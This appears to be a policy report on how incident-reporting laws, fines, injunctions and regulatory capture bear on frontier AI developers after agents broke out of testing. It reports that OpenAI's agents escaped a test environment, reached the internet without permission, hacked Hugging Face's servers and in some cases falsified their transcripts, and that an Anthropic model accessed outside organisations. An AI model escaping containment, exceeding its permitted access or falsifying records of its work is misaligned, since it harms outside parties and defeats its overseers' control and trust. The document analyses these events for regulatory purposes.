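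LawAI also suggests rewarding companies that report. Aviation regulators protect people from punishment if they report certain safety problems, because the regulators value the information more than the penalty. Under the Code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could go further and promise lighter enforcement to developers that report everything. A careless developer might then escape punishment by reporting promptly, so the promise would need an exception for repeated or reckless failures.

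### California's four categories

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides these into four categories. The first covers a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour.

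| Event | What must also be true | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | The right kind of event, an unsupervised cyberattack, but far too small |
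| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Arguably a loss of control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which avoids the doubt about property in the EU rules. Damage to data counts if it exceeds a billion dollars.

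Lawyers disagree only about the deception category. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena analyzed it in July, when little was public, and thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve their task. The case for deception has since become stronger, because some agents falsified their transcripts. The test was meant to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. The hardest requirement to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries to be far from the mass casualties the act is meant to address.

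Agents able to take over a company's servers in half a day could reasonably be said to show increased risk, but the developer is the first to decide whether the category applies, and it will usually have to decide before anyone has finished investigating. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law makes a report depend on conclusions that only the report and its follow-up could establish.

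Requiring reports only after an injury keeps their number small and gives companies an easy rule to follow. It also suits the act's focus on catastrophe. Yet according to the legislature's own findings, reporting should alert the government to "ongoing and emerging risks", and the government would learn of deaths or a billion dollars in damage without a report. The thresholds exclude many of the events from which officials could learn with the least harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that none of these events triggered the Californian law.

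The act's defenders see it as a first step in gathering evidence. Regulating too early can lock in bad rules, but waiting can leave people exposed, so the state trusts developers to manage risks and disclose what they do, and gives public bodies ways to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach but accepts that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The evidence on the Hugging Face incident came from the companies and outside evaluators, not through the act.

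### What a Californian report would contain

Even when an incident must be reported, the report would contain little detail. The developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services has to review the report, but the act doesn't let it order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up.

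Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal danger before an accident. But the act only requires developers to summarize assessments they have made, so a company that looks for risks less carefully has less to disclose.

In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend amendments to the law, including a definition of critical safety incident that covers loss of control like that in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI, which opposed the law before it passed, now also wants a stronger version. LawAI has drafted the most detailed proposals, which mainly list events that a developer can observe without having to judge whether they could lead to catastrophe. Developers would have to report at once if a model got around their controls or carried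 out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not it did harm.

That change would have mattered here. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had counted as discovering a reportable incident, SB 53's 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report it to the state by about 10 June, four weeks before the July breakout. Under the present act, even if the Hugging Face attack had qualified, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, two weeks after disclosing it voluntarily. The earlier report would have helped only if a state official had understood it and had the power to press OpenAI for more.

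LawAI therefore also wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, direct the developer to investigate particular questions, and bring in outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training. SB 53 now applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the prototype passed that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will increasingly fall below it.

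Broader reporting duties could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, because frontier developers test models constantly and agents often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at the time of an event and a fuller account later, with periodic summaries for less urgent matters. That would reduce engineers' paperwork during an emergency, but officials would still have to read all the reports.

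New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same words as California's law, so an amendment in California would not change the definition in the other two states. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it does not apply to events that the definition excludes.

### Executive Order 14409 and the power to ask

No federal statute requires a developer to show the government a frontier model before release. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities, the White House considered a compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order President Trump issued in June made participation voluntary.

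Under EO 14409, national security agencies build classified benchmarks to test models for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early to strengthen their defences.

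The tests are secret because publishing them could teach attackers what to try and let developers train their models to do well on them. But the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake and that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while officials with security clearances keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

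This would make errors less likely without making the review compulsory or broader. The order is about cyber capabilities, and access begins only as a release approaches. OpenAI was never going to release its research prototype, so the review would not have covered it.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The US government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so, though no law required it to. This is the clearest case so far of an American government holding back a frontier model, and it shows that a government can have the practical power to stop a model before a legislature grants that power.

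Companies have good reasons to agree to such requests. The federal government is a large customer, controls exports and can cause them problems in other ways. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, as CSIS describes. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may comply before it is ordered to.

The delay also applied only to the public release. OpenAI kept using the model internally, and Sol's agents were among those that escaped on 8 July, the day before release. Keeping a model off the market does little to address dangers inside the developer's own systems.

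If a company refuses, the government has to find an existing statute that it can apply. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example, although in that case the company wanted restrictions and the government didn't. Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and removed its products from military systems. A federal judge in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

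The government can back informal pressure with leverage, but that leverage depends on how much a company sells to the government or needs from it, which has little to do with how dangerous the company's models are. There is also no published standard for when a company should expect a request or how to satisfy it.

The president's refusal is harder to overcome. If the White House doesn't want to make a request, no official has a legal duty to make one, and no citizen or court can compel one. A statute can help by giving an agency duties that continue when the president loses interest, though the president can still weaken the agency.

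American law might also punish the developer afterwards. According to LawAI, prosecutors have a plausible argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers break-ins by AI agents. They would first have to settle what "intent" means when no employee told the agent to attack. LawAI recommends that Congress extend the law to companies that recklessly let their agents break into other people's systems.

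### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for a federal regulator that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would set up the regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave states free to pass stricter laws.

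| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Conditions for release | The model meets government safety standards | The developer obtains approval first | No binding federal safety standards |
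| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Introduced in July, since revised |

MONITOR would come closest to licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe its approval requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under MONITOR, however, a developer could no longer refuse to take part.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. It grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its original sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the time from draft to bill at seven weeks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft had dropped the requirement of actual harm from its definition of a critical safety incident, which would remove the main obstacle in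 SB 53. The draft's definition also left out deception of the developer. The July bill kept California's 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows, so a smaller but equally capable model could fall below it.

SAFE is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as testing models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. The centre could, in effect, forbid a company from fully automating its research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

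The sponsors' description is more restrained. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and "due process". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so its strongest provisions may change.

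Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the bill became law in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt models but would lack the inspections that would show when to do so. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, which is an argument for starting with the evaluators and leaving the more complicated rules for later.

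None of the three bills is close to passing. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Broad powers after *Loper Bright*

AI laws tend to use broad terms because legislators can't predict what the next models will do. A regulator may have to decide what counts as "meaningful" oversight or an unacceptable danger. In the United States, a court may then have to decide whether the regulator read the law correctly.

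For forty years, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a statute was ambiguous, a court accepted the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still draw on the agency's expertise.

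Suppose the Commerce Department's testing centre used SAFE to order a developer to limit its use of AI agents in research, and the developer argued that the act did not cover such an order. Before 2024 the centre would have needed only a reasonable reading of the act. Now it must persuade the court that its reading is the best one, and a judge can suspend the order while the case continues. This gives a company with much to lose from a pause more reason to sue, and a cautious agency more reason to avoid using a power it is unsure it has.

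Under the ruling, Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. If a statute tells the centre to define "meaningful human oversight", a court checks that the definition stays within the limits Congress set and that the agency reasoned properly. Courts also still give agencies considerable latitude on technical findings of fact, such as how often a model attacked during a test. The bills' sponsors can therefore protect a broad power by stating who may fill in its details.

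*Loper Bright* concerned a detail of this kind. The government required herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, and the owners objected that the fisheries statute did not say they had to pay. If Congress places evaluators inside AI companies, it would be wise to specify in the statute who pays them.

Judges who decide for themselves can also side with the government. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court interpreted a phrase about people who might "otherwise manipulate" a product that the government buys. The majority gave "manipulate" its broad dictionary sense and required no bad intent. LawAI argues that on this reading almost any deliberate design choice could make a supplier a security risk, which is far from the covert sabotage that Congress had discussed. The majority also deferred to the Pentagon's judgement that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security.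 Courts may therefore be more likely to side with a regulator that can present an AI danger as a security threat than with one that relies on ordinary safety law.

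## Whether penalties can change what large AI firms do

Most AI laws rely on fines to make companies obey. Whether a fine works depends partly on what a company gains by breaking the law. For a frontier developer, a few months' lead over its competitors may be worth more than the largest fine it could receive.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. If a company cares only about money, a fine *F* that it has a probability *p* of paying deters a breach worth *G* only when

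*p* × *F* > *G*.

A state can therefore deter the same breach with a small fine that offenders nearly always pay or a large one that they rarely pay. The large fine is cheaper for the state, which can raise *F* by a vote but must pay inspectors to raise *p*. But AI laws cap *F*, so no amount of inspection can deter a breach that is worth more to the firm than the maximum fine.

### The maximum fines

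The EU has the highest maximum fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

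SB 53 allows California to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), they apply to large developers that don't publish the required documents, make false statements, fail to report an incident or depart from their own safety frameworks. Legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

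New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported. At that rate, the company very quickly takes in enough to cover the maximum fines.

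| Law | Maximum fine for OpenAI | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | Half an hour |

A court could find several violations in one episode, but California would need 1,500 of them to match the European maximum.

### Where the European fine stops deterring

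Suppose that OpenAI could release a model early by skipping a safety assessment that the AI Act requires, and that the model would add 10% to its revenue. OpenAI's revenue is about $4.2 billion a month, so releasing the model a month early would bring in about $420 million. The table shows how likely the full $1.5 billion fine would have to be for its expected cost to exceed the gain. The last column counts only profit, assuming that OpenAI keeps 40% of the extra revenue after paying to run the model. The 10% and 40% figures are illustrative.

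| Head start | Extra revenue | Probability needed if all of it is gain | Probability needed if 40% is profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $0.1 billion | 6% | 3% |
| One month | $0.42 billion | 28% | 11% |
| Three months | $1.25 billion | 83% | 33% |
| Six months | $2.5 billion | No probability is enough | 67% |
| One year | $5 billion | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

These are the probabilities that the Commission notices the breach, proves it, chooses a fine near the maximum and successfully defends it in court. If it notices half of such breaches, proves its case in 60% of those and typically fines a third of the maximum, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.6 × $0.5 billion, or $150 million. That would deter a firm from breaching the rules to gain a one-week head start, but not a one-month head start, even on the profit figures.

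The assumption that regulators would notice half of all breaches may also be optimistic. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the office also runs a reporting channel for whistleblowers, who could raise the chance of detection far more cheaply than inspectors can.

For now, even the $1.5 billion overstates the maximum fine, because it is based on annualised revenue. That is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which only approximates turnover in a financial year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. If the Commission fined the company in December 2026 and took 2025 as the preceding year, the maximum would be about $390 million, or three days of current revenue. Even if OpenAI were certain to be fined that amount, it could earn more than that from a month's head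 start. The faster a company grows, the smaller the maximum fine is relative to what the company can gain, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover.

### What the theory leaves out

Firms that expect one company to win most of the market can gain much more from a breach than a few months' sales. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion. If skipping a test raises a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, the breach is worth $10 billion, nearly seven times the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Even if that fine were certain, it would deter only breaches that raised the developer's chance by less than 0.15 percentage points. Some people at these companies also believe that the world will be safer if they win, and a fine doesn't change that belief.

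Customers and investors may punish a company more heavily than the state does. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no reputational loss. False accounts give investors reason to distrust a company, whereas pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with the polluter. A break-in at another company's servers is more like pollution, so a developer's concern for its reputation may do little to protect outsiders.

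Becker's condition also treats a company as one person. In practice, managers decide whether to comply, and shareholders pay the fine. A manager whose pay depends on growth may take a risk that isn't worthwhile for the shareholders. One who fears dismissal or prosecution may refuse to break a rule even when the company would profit from it.

Finally, people often obey rules because they think they should, and a small fine can weaken that motive. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres. When six of them began fining parents who collected their children late, lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A company with a legal department differs from a parent, but it could easily treat a $1 million penalty as part of the cost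 of a launch.

### Facebook and European data protection

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier promise about users' privacy. It was the largest privacy penalty any regulator had imposed. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the share that the AI Act allows, and nearly a quarter of its profit. Yet Facebook's shares rose on news of the settlement, because investors had expected a fine of this size and the settlement did not restrict the company's advertising business. Facebook's revenue grew by 27% in 2019.

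Besides the fine, the settlement required Facebook to review the privacy risks of new products, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter, with criminal penalties for false certification. Facebook's parent company, Meta, said in early 2025 that it had spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, more than the fine. That suggests the continuing obligations changed its practices more than the fine did, though spending is a poor measure of privacy. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too.

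European data protection law has a higher ceiling than the AI Act, at 4% of worldwide turnover. Its record fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The campaigner Max Schrems had first complained about the practice ten years earlier. The fine was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in fines on all companies across Europe between May 2018 and January 2025, equal to about two weeks of Meta's 2024 revenue.

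The law may have changed companies' behavior even though the fines were small. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertisers and analytics firms, by 15% for EU users in the week after the law took effect, long before any large fine. By the end of 2018, use had returned to its old level. Companies plausibly prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it didn't come. If so, the AI Office's first few cases will matter more than the 3% ceiling on fines, because developers will use those cases to estimate their own chances of being fined.

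### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office has so far mostly asked questions. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked developers of the most capable models about their duties to manage risk.

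Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

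The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months after gaining its powers, it had demanded information but could not yet fine either company for the incidents. That isn't unusually slow. Under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million two years after opening proceedings in December 2023, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

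Lawyers quoted by Constantin also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If a court agreed, regulators could not fine a firm under the Act for a breakout during testing, however high the maximum fine.

Fines are better suited to getting evidence out of a company than to stopping a profitable release. The Commission knows at once whether a company has answered, so *p* is close to one, and an honest answer usually costs little. Article 101 punishes refusals and misleading answers in their own right, with fines of up to the same 3%, though a misleading answer is harder to detect than a missing one.

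### Florida's attempt to halt new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sought a much stronger remedy. His *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June 2026, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, PPC Land reported. Such penalties could exceed any in the AI laws. In a state of 23 million people, 150,000 violations would be enough to match the EU maximum, although a court would have to decide what counts as one violation.

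On 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion also seeks to keep children off ChatGPT and end misleading claims about its safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier cited as evidence the Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks and an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. His lawyers also used OpenAI's own calls for regulation against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." By then Uthmeier had widened his separate investigation of the company to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

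There were no reports of a ruling on the motion by early December. Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that the lawsuit had spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge there returned it to state court in September.

A judge would have good reasons to hesitate before granting a temporary injunction. A plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Florida is suing under consumer protection law, largely over how OpenAI presents ChatGPT and treats children, which isn't closely related to how the company tests research models in California. The judge would also have to define an independent guardrail and find someone able to check it. A narrower order, such as one about children's accounts, would be easier to grant and enforce but would do nothing about agents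 escaping from tests.

### Remedies other than fines

Withdrawal from the market can cost a company more than a fine. If Europe brought in a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, two months' exclusion would cost the company about $1.7 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine. The threat also grows with the value of the model, whereas the maximum fine is a fixed percentage of last year's turnover.

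At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. The authority didn't fine OpenAI until December 2024, and the company appealed the €15 million penalty. The order brought quick changes, but they were inexpensive, and Italy might not have prevailed if it had demanded that OpenAI retrain its model.

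If a developer defied a Commission order to restrict or withdraw a model, the AI Act's penalty would be the same 3% fine. But the defiance would be obvious, and European businesses would be wary of building products on a model the Commission had banned.

Courts have stronger means of enforcement, since a judge can hold a company in contempt and keep raising the penalty. In April 2025 a federal judge in California found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed an order to loosen its App Store payment rules, and referred the company and one of its executives to prosecutors. Apple changed the rules within days, after years of litigation. Its disobedience was easier to prove than a breach of a general duty to develop AI safely would be, because the order concerned a specific rule whose effects anyone could check.

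Personal liability reaches the people who make the decisions. After the FTC settlement, Facebook shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors, alleging that the company had overpaid to keep him out of the case. The directors denied wrongdoing and settled in 2025. If the allegation was right, the company was willing to pay a great deal to protect one man from personal liability. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no European office, €30.5 million. Earlier European fines had not changed Clearview's conduct, so the authority then began examining whether it could hold the directors personally responsible.

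Penalties may lead managers to avoid learning things that could make them liable. OpenAI's incident leaders did not realise in early July that the agents had been communicating. A law that punished only those who knowingly ignored a danger would probably have spared them, and might have encouraged others to ask fewer questions. A better law would make a named executive responsible for having a working system of alerts and investigations, so that ignorance would be no defence.

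A large developer can lose a public contract without losing much revenue. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract, for example, was worth up to $200 million, or 0.4% of its current annualised revenue. A wider ban does more damage if it also leads private contractors to drop the company's products, as Anthropic feared when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk.

### Firms that governments depend on

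All these remedies depend on a government being willing to hurt the company. Critics object that governments won't hurt a company that their economies or armed forces rely on. The Florida Attorney General asserts in the complaint that AI accounts for over a third of US stock market value. If so, an order that seriously damaged the leading developers could also damage pensions and public finances.

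Governments have held back for such reasons before. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it, and paid $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution in the United States. The following year the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could harm the economy. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped its criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX crashes in a $1.1 billion deal. A conviction could have endangered Boeing's defence contracts, although prosecutors cited the uncertainty of a trial.

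The EU depends on American technology and trade, but it has fined American companies. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its law on digital markets. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, and President Trump threatened trade retaliation. Each fine was far below the legal maximum of 10% of turnover, and Apple's was about 0.15%. Dependence may therefore affect the size of a penalty more than the decision to impose one. But the Commission also had other reasons for restraint, including that the digital markets law was new.

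Enforcement of AI law faces similar pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November campaigners were urging European leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act while Brussels hoped for a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections. A large fine on OpenAI could make that agreement harder to reach, and the Commission might delay or reduce a fine for that reason without saying so.

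Military use doesn't always protect an AI company from penalties. The US government excluded Claude even though the armed forces were using it. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI instead, and it was punishing Anthropic for insisting on restrictions, not for building a dangerous model. A government has the most freedom to punish a developer when competitors can take over that developer's work. It would have much less if one company pulled far ahead, or if a safety problem affected all of them and fixing it meant stopping them all at once.

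## Regulatory capture and political control of regulators

A regulator with good engineers, wide powers and heavy penalties may still never act against a company. One reason is regulatory capture, in which the industry has steered the regulator into serving the industry's interests. Another is political control, in which an elected leader tells the regulator what to do. Reformers need to know which problem they have, because the remedies conflict. Insulating an agency from politicians removes a check on its closeness to industry, while putting it directly under a president means companies have only one person to win over.

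### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture began with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler treated regulation as something an industry can acquire, because the state can grant subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. In exchange, the industry offers politicians votes and money. Firms are more likely than voters to organise because each firm has much more at stake. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses this line to argue against laws written for particular technologies.

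Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture both broadly and narrowly. In the broad sense, it is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which includes nearly all lobbying, even lobbying that improves a law. In the narrow sense, it is the manipulation of an agency by the monopolies it is supposed to control. The narrow definition excludes legislatures, and it doesn't fit frontier AI well because the field has several competing developers.

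Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, then show that policy repeatedly moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the shift. This definition covers industries that loosen rules as well as those that turn rules against rivals. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps the public but less than it should.

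A weak AI law alone doesn't meet this standard, because legislators may have misunderstood the technology or voters may have cared more about cheap products.

Industry can influence officials in three main ways. First, a company can appeal to their interests by donating to a campaign or hiring an official who treated it gently. Second, it can control what they know, so even an honest official may choose what the company wants after seeing only the test results the company selected. Third, officials may share the industry's outlook, which affects what they find reasonable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bank regulators tended to adopt the views of people they admired or knew socially, which the legal scholar James Kwak called "cultural capture".

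Each form of capture needs its own remedy. A ban on moving straight from a regulator to a developer doesn't address the bias of an official who sincerely admires the developer's engineers. The remedies can also deprive the state of expertise. UK AISI learned to test frontier models largely by hiring from industry, but such hiring can also lead regulators to share the industry's outlook.

### Consultation, politics and two hard cases

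Regulators have to talk to developers, who know things about their models that nobody else does. One way to tell consultation from capture is to ask whether an official would have made the same decision after hearing equally expert advice from someone with no stake in the outcome.

Companies including Google and Microsoft have helped pay for technically trained staff in congressional offices that work on AI. In Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a former congressional staffer says that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be capture, or the staff may know that a proposed rule wouldn't work. The office can check by showing the draft to an engineer at a university or national laboratory. If the engineer raises the same objection as the industry-funded adviser, the objection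 is more likely to be sound; if not, the office has reason for suspicion. The check is imperfect because many academics also depend on industry money.

An elected government is entitled to change a regulator's priorities, even in a company's favour, so control by elected leaders needs a different test. The test is whether a named leader made the decision openly, through a process the law provides, and gave reasons that voters and legislators could reject.

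In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Lighter rules would have helped the French developer Mistral, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped found the company, was lobbying for them. President Emmanuel Macron argued publicly that Europe should not regulate technology it had yet to produce. The governments' position passes the test for political control, because they took it openly and the European Parliament was able to resist. The final act kept binding rules. Mistral could still have captured the leaders themselves, but proving that would take evidence that France would have taken a different position without the lobbying.

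### What policy experts report

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to study how AI companies influence American policy. They interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and four of the interviews were with experts in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. The table shows the number of interviews in which interviewees identified each channel as important.

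| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which dangers and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often at private dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
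| Status | Officials defer to executives' fame or technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content, host events with news outlets or befriend journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies and investors give money or favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies slow down the bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

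Interviewees mentioned information and outlook more often than money, but the interviews took place before most of the AI industry's election spending. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and most did not think industry had already captured US policy.

Interviews can't prove capture. These counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, which may differ from how often companies use it or whether it works. The researchers also did not choose interviewees at random, and they showed them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. A dinner guest can report that a company hosted officials and seemed pleased with the event, but can't know whether the resulting rule would otherwise have been stricter. The public interest was also hard to define. Harm prevention came up in 15 interviews, but the experts named 14 goals for regulation in all, some of which conflict.

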